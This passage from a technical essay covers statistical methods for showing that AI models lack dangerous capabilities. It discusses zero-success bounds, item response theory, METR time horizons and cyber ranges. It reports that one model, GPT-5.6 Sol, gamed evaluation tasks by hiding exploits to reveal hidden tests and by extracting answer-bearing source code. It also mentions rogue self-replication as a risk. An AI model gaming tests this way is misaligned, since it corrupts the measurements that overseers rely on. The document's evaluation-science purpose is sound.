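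On two collections of competition mathematics problems, the shortcut formula had average errors of 13 and 15 percentage points, and the mixture reduced them to 5 and 7. On 3,600 science questions, it reduced the error from 14 points to 1.4. But unbiased estimators were more accurate than the mixture on every collection when there were enough attempts to use them. The assumption is therefore useful for extrapolating, but not for replacing attempts the evaluator has already made.

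The forecasts are still imprecise on small task sets. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average, depending on the measure. For all 20 models tested, they contained the value calculated from all 80 attempts. With 3,600 questions, the intervals for one model averaged less than 3 points wide. Evaluations with a few dozen tasks will usually be closer to the 30-task case.

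A wrong assumption can also produce a confident but inaccurate forecast. In the GSM8K data, Llama-3-70B succeeded at one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, and at every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. Singh and Singh found that a single beta distribution couldn't represent this hard problem, and it understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. On the other three sets it overstated the failure rate, which makes a model look less capable than it is, but the errors were modest. For the 8B model on MATH, the forecast pass@1,000 was 91%, compared with about 93% in the data.

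The intervals of Tironi and colleagues aren't valid for the running example, because they require the best-fitting parameters to lie inside the allowed range, and with 400 failures those parameters lie at its edge. An evaluator can instead assume a fixed correlation between attempts at the same task and calculate the highest pass@k consistent with the failures. The next table gives the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals, calculated with a beta distribution and the two correlations used earlier, 0.43 from the worked example and 0.74 from programming problems.

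| Assumption about the tasks | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the worst case is that all tasks are equally hard) | 8.8% | 60% | 99.99% |
| Beta distribution, correlation 0.43 | 8.8% | 16% | 23% |
| Beta distribution, correlation 0.74 | 8.8% | 12% | 16% |
| The model always solves a task or never does | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

All four rows agree on pass@10, which the evaluator measured. At 1,000 attempts, the limit depends more on the assumption than on the data. Assuming a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.43 would change the limit from almost meaningless to a fairly reassuring 23%, but the 400 failures can't show whether that assumption is right. The same problem affected the earlier bounds on mean success.

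The alternative is to make as many attempts at each task as the attacker could. If the model failed 100 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, the limit on pass@100 would be 8.8%, with no assumption about difficulty needed. At Irregular's price of $3.81 per run, those 4,000 attempts would cost about $15,000. Getting the same limit for pass@1,000 would take 40,000 attempts and cost about $150,000. Tasks that keep a model working for hours would cost far more.

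## Item response theory and tasks of unequal difficulty

The zero-success bound treats each group of tasks separately. In the running example, the bound for hard tasks uses only the ten hard tasks, so it allows a success rate of up to 26% on them and ignores the 30 failures on easier tasks. But a model that fails easy tasks seems unlikely to succeed at hard ones. Item response theory (IRT) quantifies this by placing the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. Exam boards use IRT for tests such as the SAT, and it can also be applied to AI systems.

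With plausible task difficulties, IRT lowers the upper bound on the success rate for hard tasks from 26% to about 0.5%. This extra precision relies on assuming that success on all 40 tasks depends on a single ability.

### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which takes three steps to build:

1. Give each AI system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale.
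2. Assume that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depend only on the gap between them. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds on every task by e, or about 2.72, so the odds are e^(θ − b).
3. Convert the odds back into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A system succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is two points above the difficulty, 12% if it is two points below, and 1.8% if it is four points below.

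The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* a for each task, which sets how sharply success depends on ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As ability goes from one point below a task's difficulty to one point above, the chance of success rises from 38% to 62% if the discrimination, a, is 0.5, from 27% to 73% if a is 1, and from 12% to 88% if a is 2. A negative discrimination means that better systems do worse on the task, which usually points to a scoring error.

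Real tasks often differ in discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. These benchmarks measure behaviour, not dangerous capabilities, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that capability tasks have equal discrimination. Evaluators still use the Rasch model because it estimates one parameter per task instead of two, which helps when they have results from only a few systems.

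### Estimating difficulty from other systems' results

Task difficulties have to come from the results of other AI systems. The Rasch model makes this possible because ability cancels out when comparing two tasks. If a system solves exactly one of tasks A and B, the odds that it solved A are

e^(θ − b_A) / e^(θ − b_B) = e^(b_B − b_A)

Suppose 27 systems solve A but not B, and 10 solve B but not A. The natural logarithm of 27/10 is about 1, so B is about one point harder than A. In practice, software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Only the differences between these values affect the predictions, so the zero point is a convention, often set at the average ability of the systems tested.

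In the simulations of *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), adding tasks made the ability estimates more precise, while testing more systems improved the estimates of task parameters such as difficulty. An evaluator with only 40 tasks can therefore still estimate how difficult those tasks are, and do so well, given results from enough other systems.

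The number of test-takers needed depends on the item response model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), a study of exam questions for students, cites a traditional guideline of about 500 for the two-parameter model. It adds that 50 to 100 can be acceptable if discriminations are modest and the test has at least 25 questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used answers from 1,000 language models to 14,042 general-knowledge questions. Difficulties estimated from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99. However, many of the models were closely related, and together they represented only 50 combinations of model family and size.

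With fewer systems, chance results can look like properties of the tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the share to 68%.

Agent evaluations usually involve even fewer systems, because every attempt is expensive. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to 250 tasks with just 11 agents, each making four attempts per task. The agents had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real software, which is defensive work, but attackers also need to find vulnerabilities. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the middle two and 42% for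 the other five. An estimated 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) were too hard for the strongest agent to solve more than half the time.

Twenty of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent. For such tasks, the results give only a lower bound on difficulty, and without a prior the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capability evaluations, where the tasks that no system has solved may be the ones that matter most.

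### Ability after total failure

Once evaluators know the tasks' difficulties, they usually estimate a new model's ability by finding the value of θ that makes its results most likely. This doesn't work if the model fails every task, because the lower the ability, the more likely total failure is. As the textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* explains, a score of zero corresponds to an ability of minus infinity in both the Rasch and two-parameter models.

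The evaluator can still calculate an upper bound. Suppose the difficulties in the running example are −2 for the 10 easy tasks, 0 for the 20 medium tasks and 2 for the 10 hard tasks, and consider only the first attempt at each. The chance of failing one task is 1/(1 + e^(θ − b)), so the 95% upper bound on ability is the solution of

1 / [(1 + e^(θ + 2))¹⁰ × (1 + e^θ)²⁰ × (1 + e^(θ − 2))¹⁰] = 0.05

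This gives θ ≈ −3.37. The next table compares it with the bounds from each group of tasks alone and converts each bound into success rates.

| Tasks failed | Upper bound on ability | Success on easy tasks | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −3.37 | 20% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 easy only | −3.05 | 26% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 medium only | −1.82 | 54% | 14% | 2.1% |
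| 10 hard only | 0.95 | 95% | 72% | 26% |

The easy tasks provide almost all the evidence. If a model fails them, the evaluator can put an upper bound of 0.6% on its success rate on hard tasks without running any. Failing only the hard tasks is weak evidence about ability, because a model that passes 95% of easy tasks could still fail all ten hard ones.

These figures depend heavily on the discrimination parameter, a, which the evaluator has to estimate from other systems' results. With the same difficulties, the bound on hard tasks would be 2.2% if a were 0.5 for every task instead of 1, and 0.01% if a were 2. Errors in the difficulties also change the bound. If the ten "easy" tasks were really as hard as the medium ones, it would rise from 0.5% to 1.3%.

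The calculation uses only first attempts because the Rasch model assumes attempts are independent given ability and difficulty. Including all ten attempts would lower the bound on hard tasks to 0.04%, which is lower than repeated attempts at the same task can justify.

The other way to get a finite result is to use a prior. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* describes two common estimates that do this: the most probable ability and the average ability, given the prior and the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, this prior puts 95% of the posterior below an ability of −2.4, or a 1.2% success rate on hard tasks. With a standard deviation of 3, the figures are −3.7 and 0.3%. The narrower prior gives the more cautious answer here because it assigns little probability to very low abilities.

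### When skills are uneven

The Rasch model assumes that if one task is harder than another for one system, it is harder for every system. A system trained heavily on one kind of problem could violate this assumption. For example, it might break a difficult cipher but fail easy web-hacking tasks because it handles a browser badly.

Suppose a model always solves one kind of hard task and fails everything else. If that kind makes up a tenth of the hard tasks in the population, a random sample of ten hard tasks has a 35% chance of including none of it. With such a sample, the model would fail all 40 tasks, and the bound on its success rate on hard tasks would be 0.5%, although the true rate is 10%. The 26% bound from the hard tasks alone would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on the easy tasks.

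The Rasch model can also mislead after a success. When all systems attempt the same tasks, its ability estimate depends only on how many tasks a system solves, not on which ones. A system that solves one of the 40 tasks gets an estimated ability of about −4.5 and a predicted success rate of 0.15% on hard tasks, even if the task it solved was hard. Under the Rasch model, however, a single success has a 78% chance of being on an easy task, 21% on a medium one and only 1.4% on a hard one. If it is on a hard task, the evaluator should doubt that a single ability scale fits the system and investigate the skill that task tests, rather than report the low ability estimate.

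*Person-fit statistics* apply the same idea to longer patterns of results. They measure how improbable a system's successes and failures are at its estimated ability, and flag systems that fail easy tasks while passing hard ones. But if a system fails every task, its results match what the Rasch model predicts for a very weak system. Person-fit statistics therefore can't detect uneven skills in this case, which is when a claim of absence depends most on detecting them.

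There is some evidence that current agents have uneven skills. In the CWE-bench results, three leading agents each solved between 193 and 198 tasks in four attempts, but only 159 tasks were solved by all three, and 226 were solved by at least one. The best agent also varied by vulnerability class. Some of this variation is probably luck, since the agents had similar overall scores and each class had only 17 to 40 tasks. Still, the results suggest that an agent's overall score is a poor guide to whether it can solve a particular task.

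### Ability and average accuracy are different quantities

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation rests on a theory of what capability is, which evaluators usually leave unstated. Reporting average accuracy follows *classical test theory*, in which a score is a true value plus random error and every question counts equally. IRT instead treats capability as a hidden quantity that produces the results. If one system attempts only medium tasks and another only hard tasks, and each solves half, their accuracy is the same, but their abilities under the Rasch model are 0 and 2. In the two-parameter model, systems with equal accuracy on the same tasks can also differ in ability, because successes on tasks with high discrimination count for more.

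Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight sets of questions. Accuracy and IRT ability estimates generally ranked the models in the same order. But one model had the same accuracy on two sets and a higher estimated ability on the set with harder questions.

In the running example, the two approaches give similar results for the whole task set. The upper bound on average success is 7.2% without IRT, and an ability of −3.37 implies an average of 6.9% over the 40 tasks. For the hard tasks, however, the bound is 26% without IRT and 0.5% with it. Jo and Wilson, who don't claim that one theory is correct, recommend stating which theory an evaluation uses and checking whether the conclusion holds under another. A claim that the model succeeds at less than 1% of hard tasks would fail this check, so a report that gives the 0.5% bound should also give the 26% bound.

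They also describe *cognitive diagnostic models*, which replace the single ability with a list of separate skills. In one version, a system that has every skill a task requires succeeds except for occasional slips, while a system missing any of them succeeds only by guessing. This version gives a better reason to use easy tasks. Suppose a cyberattack requires the model to read compiled code, and a model with that skill fails simple code-reading tasks 10% of the time. If its slips are independent, it would fail three such tasks in a row only once in 1,000 times. Three failures would therefore be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill and so can't carry out the attack.

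This argument holds only if the skill is necessary. In another version of these models, any one of several skills is enough, and failing the tests of one skill isn't evidence of lacking the others. An AI system may also complete a task in a way that human experts wouldn't. Jo and Wilson warn more generally that AI systems make systematic errors where these theories assume random ones, for instance when the wording of a question changes. An AI system could fail all the easy tasks because they share a format it handles badly, and an evaluator using any of these theories couldn't distinguish that from low ability without varying the format.

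### Which tasks are most informative

*Fisher information* measures how much a task reveals about ability. In the Rasch model, the chance of success, p, rises with ability at a rate of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single result. Information is the square of that rate divided by the variance, so it also equals p(1 − p), or a²p(1 − p) if the model includes a discrimination parameter a. It is highest when p is 50%. A task that a system solves half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it solves 1% of the time, because the system was almost certain to fail the harder task.

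*Adaptive testing* uses this result to choose tasks. After each attempt, the evaluator updates the ability estimate and picks the task that is most informative at that level. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *SecProbe* to write new tasks when the existing ones were too easy or too hard. Their software built 353 vulnerability-repair tasks, and they tested nine models on them, each with two sets of supporting software. The best combination of model and supporting software solved 28% of the tasks.

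To test whether adaptive choice needs fewer tasks on new models, Luo and colleagues estimated the task parameters from six of the nine models and then assessed the other three. Adaptive choice took 140 tasks to bring the typical error in estimated ability down to 0.15 points, compared with 181 for random choice. They measured the error against the two-parameter model's own estimate from all 353 tasks, so the experiment shows that adaptive testing reaches that estimate with fewer tasks but doesn't test whether the estimate is correct. The Rasch model ranked the agents almost identically to the two-parameter model (a rank correlation of 0.96). That is reassuring for comparing agents, but two statistical models can produce the same ranking and still give different estimates of the share of hard tasks a weak agent solves, such as 0.5% and 2%.

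For an evaluation with a few dozen tasks, choosing tasks adaptively may save very little. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested this with 30 agents on a software-engineering benchmark. They predicted each agent's ability in advance from earlier results for its language model and supporting software. That prediction was about as accurate as running ten random tasks. But after about 40 tasks, random and adaptive choice gave similar errors.

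Showing that a capability is absent is a narrower aim than measuring ability, and the useful tasks are those that a dangerous model would usually pass. The next table shows how many failures are needed to rule out a given success rate on hard tasks at the 95% level. Each count uses tasks of a single difficulty and assumes that the Rasch model holds.

| Success rate on hard tasks to rule out | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
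|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 42 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 407 | 57 |

Seven failures on easy tasks provide as much evidence as 299 failures on hard ones. A small evaluation would therefore need far fewer tasks, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that performance on both groups depends on a single ability.

A good task set should also include some tasks that the model passes. Suppose the evaluator in the running example adds ten very easy tasks, with a difficulty of −4, and the model solves five. The estimate of its ability is now finite, at about −4.4, which implies a success rate of 0.16% on hard tasks. The upper bound on that rate falls only slightly, from 0.5% to about 0.4%. The more important benefit is that the five successes show that the tools and the scoring work, since the 40 failures alone could have come from a broken setup.

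### Predicting difficulty without running the tasks

Estimating difficulty from other systems' results is expensive, and some new tasks have no results yet, so researchers have tried to predict difficulty from the tasks themselves. For four coding benchmarks, Ge and colleagues gave a language model the problem statement, the tests, a correct solution and the surrounding code, and asked it to rate features such as the solution's complexity. They then fitted a simple formula to predict difficulty from these ratings and a numerical summary of the text.

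They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. For new tasks on the software-engineering benchmark, the predictions scored 0.84, compared with 0.72 using only each agent's average success rate and 0.945 using IRT difficulties from actual results. Predictions for new benchmarks were less accurate. On one, the best method scored 0.70, compared with 0.91 using difficulties from actual results.

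*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that AUC can make such predictions look better than they are. It uses results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including Cybench. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because differences between agents alone explain many successes and failures. Ge and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing with average success rates, so their improvement for new tasks is probably real.

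Krsteski and Meyer instead measured how well the predictions ranked tasks within a benchmark. The rank correlation with IRT difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it didn't. Predictions with a correlation of 0.23 may help a designer choose which draft tasks to try first, but they are far too weak for the running example's calculation, which relies on knowing that the easy tasks are four points easier than the hard ones.

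Comparing predicted and actual difficulty can also reveal broken tasks. Krsteski and Meyer describe a software repair task that agents completed in 9% of attempts, although its predicted difficulty was about average. An OpenAI audit had found that the task description left out necessary information. Of 138 frequently failed tasks in that audit, 59% had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. IRT can't distinguish a broken task from a difficult one, so an evaluator who selects hard tasks by their failure rate may collect many that no model could pass.

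### Choosing between easy and hard tasks

Failing an easy task is better evidence that a capability is absent than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task is better evidence that it is present than passing an easy one. In the running example, one success on an easy task, taken alone, gives a 95% lower bound on ability of −4.9, while one success on a hard task gives −0.9.

There is also a policy argument for making dangerous capability tests much harder. Withholding a model or pausing development is expensive, so decision-makers want convincing evidence of danger first. Passing a test of biological knowledge doesn't show that a model can help an amateur make a virus. A test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures is more relevant, but an amateur may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow the answer. Developers respond to each pass by making the next test slightly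 harder. If models improve faster than the tests get harder, the models could pass every available test while the evidence still seems too weak to act on.

The proposed solution is to decide in advance what result would justify costly measures, then design a test that could produce it. For example, a randomised trial could give non-experts $50,000, a basic laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have help from an AI model and the other half only the internet. If only the AI group succeeded, the result would be hard to dismiss.

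This argument is persuasive for showing that a capability is present, but much weaker for showing that it is absent. If all 20 people in the AI group failed, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would still be 14%. The result would also be little evidence about the many people who already have some laboratory training. Even if some people in the AI group succeeded, a similar success rate in the internet-only group would mean that the AI model had added little.

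A small evaluation therefore needs a range of difficulties, with the easier tasks chosen as necessary parts of the harder ones. This works well for weak models but gives less reassurance as models improve. Suppose a successor to the model in the running example solves all 10 easy tasks, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones on its first attempts. Under the Rasch model, its estimated ability is 0 and its estimated chance of solving each hard task is 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 22%. A model with a 12% chance would fail all 10 hard tasks 28% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the hard tasks would report no successes for either model, although the successor's results on the medium tasks suggest it is close to succeeding.

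## Autonomy tests and the time horizon

METR's *time horizon* puts models and tasks on one scale, as IRT does, but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR has used the horizon to support claims that models lack certain autonomous capabilities, on the grounds that a model with a horizon of a few hours can't do weeks of AI research by itself, or copy itself onto outside computers and keep the copies running.

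### How METR calculates a horizon

METR goes through five steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones than an ordinary average does. If there are no reliable timings, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and each run then counts as a success or a failure.
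3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The parameter α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the value of t at the chosen success rate. At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, which gives a task 2^(1.39/β) times shorter.
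5. For the 95% interval, METR resamples the task families, tasks and runs many times, refits the curve each time, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

This is close to a Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty, except that each AI model has its own slope. Two parameters fix the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. A model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, acknowledges this in a reply to critics (METR, 2026).

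In the running example, the model fails every task, so its best-fitting horizon is zero, but we can still calculate an upper bound. Suppose people need 8 minutes for an easy task, an hour for a medium one and 7.4 hours for a hard one, and that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. These times match the difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 in the earlier IRT calculation, so the upper bound of −3.37 on ability corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2 minutes. Resampling can't produce this bound because every resample also contains only failures.

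Small sets can cause a similar problem for strong models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied the method to 50 mathematical programming problems and got horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours for the strongest systems. The analysis discarded resamples that gave no finite horizon. If a model solves every problem in a resample, its fitted horizon is infinite, so discarding that resample can make the upper limit too low.

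### Few tasks at the long end

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks from 79 families. Thirty-one of the tasks are eight hours or longer, and the longest is about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates rather than measurements.

The long tasks largely determine the upper limit for a strong model. The previous version had 14 of them, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR increased the number of long tasks to 31, which reduced the ratio to 2.3. The next table gives this and other results on Time Horizon 1.1. The last three rows come from METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

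| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

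METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its later figures for the first three models may differ from these.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, it hid exploits in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

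A simplified calculation shows why a few runs matter. Suppose all 31 long tasks take people 16 hours, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and the shorter tasks are ignored. A model that solves a share s of the long tasks then has an estimated horizon of 16 × s/(1 − s) hours. The estimate is 46 hours with eight failures, 108 with four and 232 with two; with no failures, it has no upper limit. Even if the tasks are independent, the exact 95% interval for four failures runs from 38 to 425 hours. If one of the four failed tasks turns out to be broken and METR removes it, the estimate rises from 108 hours to 144.

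Models reached this part of the scale early in 2026. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, leaving only five it never solved. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

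*How to game the METR plot* criticises the method because a model can raise its horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting. A few unfair or unlucky failures can also keep a capable model's horizon low, and this is the more serious error when the result is used to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Testing a handful of longer tasks still leaves the time horizon uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers that the model's 50% horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. That is a reasonable best guess, but with two successes in three tasks, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is 9% to 99%.

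### What a flat stretch does to the scale

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with a smooth curve that all systems share and that can rise at any rate but never fall. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, lets tasks in a family be harder or easier together, and allows runs on the same task to be correlated. The correlation was substantial. If runs were independent, all runs should have had the same result for about 60% of system-task pairs, but they did for 83%.

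The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is therefore, on average, only slightly harder for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

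To check that the new curves weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On all 12 measures of accuracy, both versions beat a variant of METR's curve with one slope for all systems. That variant itself beat METR's original curve on 11 of the 12. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the refit barely changes the horizons of current models.

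This changes how to read a statement such as "its horizon is far below a day". A model with a 3-minute horizon is about nine doublings short of 24 hours, but that margin of safety is smaller than it looks, because more than three of those doublings lie in the flat stretch, which a small gain in ability is enough to cross. A model with a 5-hour horizon is only 2.3 doublings short of a day, though these are in a range where the scale behaves as METR assumes.

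The fit includes no tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond that point, and that checks based on a straight line wouldn't detect it. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long tasks, a model with a one-day horizon would already be close to a one-week horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian's results also support METR in one respect. The abilities estimated by their second version, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's figures therefore seem reliable for ranking models and measuring the gaps between them, even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate. However, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single ability is enough to describe a system, and that the human times are sound. Most critics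 of the method dispute one of these assumptions.

### Human times, realism and METR's replies

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although that time often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

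In its reply to critics, METR says it left out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It accepts that including these attempts would increase the measured task lengths. An evaluator claiming that a model lacks a capability should also report the higher time horizon that would result, because it is the more cautious estimate.

Other critics think the horizons are too long to reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on internal work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons predicted from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that horizons vary greatly by field. It found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual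 computer use than on software tasks.

If benchmarks overstate a model's abilities, using them to conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability errs on the safe side. This doesn't apply to every dangerous activity, because some attacks may resemble the benchmark tasks, with a clear goal and an automatic signal of success. METR also mostly builds tasks that current models can't yet do, which it admits may introduce selection bias.

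METR concedes in its reply that people overstate how precise its measurements are. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the older task set was 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR mainly defends the trend. The horizons it has measured span several orders of magnitude, so errors of a factor of two hardly affect the estimated rate of progress. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this, since no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a safety decision concerns one model, and an error of a factor of two may be as large as the safety margin.

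### When a horizon seems too short for the danger

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how a time horizon can support a claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. METR had already concluded that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or *rogue replication*, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself outside human control. The new model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the trend. METR also saw no change in the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools that would matter for these risks, and judged it a low-risk improvement.

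The measurements support the claim that this model fails at least half of self-contained software tasks that take people much longer than a few hours. To apply this to replication or research, someone has to decide how long the dangerous activity would take a person. It isn't obvious how long replication would take a person, and it may consist of steps that take an hour or two each. Research projects lasting months usually involve collaboration, but METR notes in its reply that its task set has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

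The claim also depends on the lower end of the curve, where success is rare. The next table shows the chance of success on longer tasks for the model's estimated horizon and for the upper end of that estimate's interval. It uses two illustrative slopes. Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success with the shallow slope and quarters them with the steep one.

| Human time for the task | Horizon 2 h 42 min, shallow slope | Horizon 2 h 42 min, steep slope | Horizon 5 h 50 min, shallow slope | Horizon 5 h 50 min, steep slope |
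|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 25% | 10% | 42% | 35% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 6% | 0.5% | 13% | 2% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 1.6% | 0.03% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

A model with a horizon of under three hours could therefore complete one in 16 week-long tasks. The last two rows are also entirely extrapolated, since no task in the set takes 40 hours. Under the shallow slope, the model's success rate doesn't fall to 1% until tasks take about 267 hours. Under the steep slope, it reaches 1% at 27 hours, which is still near the limit of the data.

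More runs on the existing tasks can't show which slope holds for rare successes. METR estimates in its reply that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, about as many as it takes to rule out a 1% success rate. A model that failed all 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 could still have a success rate of up to 9.2% on such tasks, or higher if tasks in the same family tend to fail together.

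A 50% horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The 6% in the table could likewise mean that a model has a small chance of completing every week-long task, which retrying would raise, or that it always completes a few of them, which might include replication. A safety case has to rule out both possibilities, so a 50% horizon is not enough, because it can't exclude either one.

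Any margin also shrinks quickly as models improve. Using Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would reach 40 hours in about 17 months at the slower rate and about 11 months at the faster one. The METR researcher mentioned earlier had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and two and a half months after its release, Opus 4.6 reached half the forecast figure.

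METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This reasoning compares the model with existing ones, much as a developer might argue that a new release is no more capable than the last. The conclusion may well be correct, but the time horizon tasks gave no useful upper bound on the model's ability.

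METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests research skills directly instead of inferring them from the length of coding tasks. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are more relevant to automated research than a time horizon in hours, because research depends on choosing good questions as well as writing code. How tightly these failures bound a model's success rate still depends on how many different problems the model attempted and how well METR elicited its abilities.

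## Published cyber and biology evaluations

Institutes that test models for hacking ability now use *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through on its own. A range is closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag challenge is, because the model has to plan a campaign and link dozens of steps. But ranges are slow to build, so an evaluation may use only one. It then has only one task, even if the model attempts it many times.

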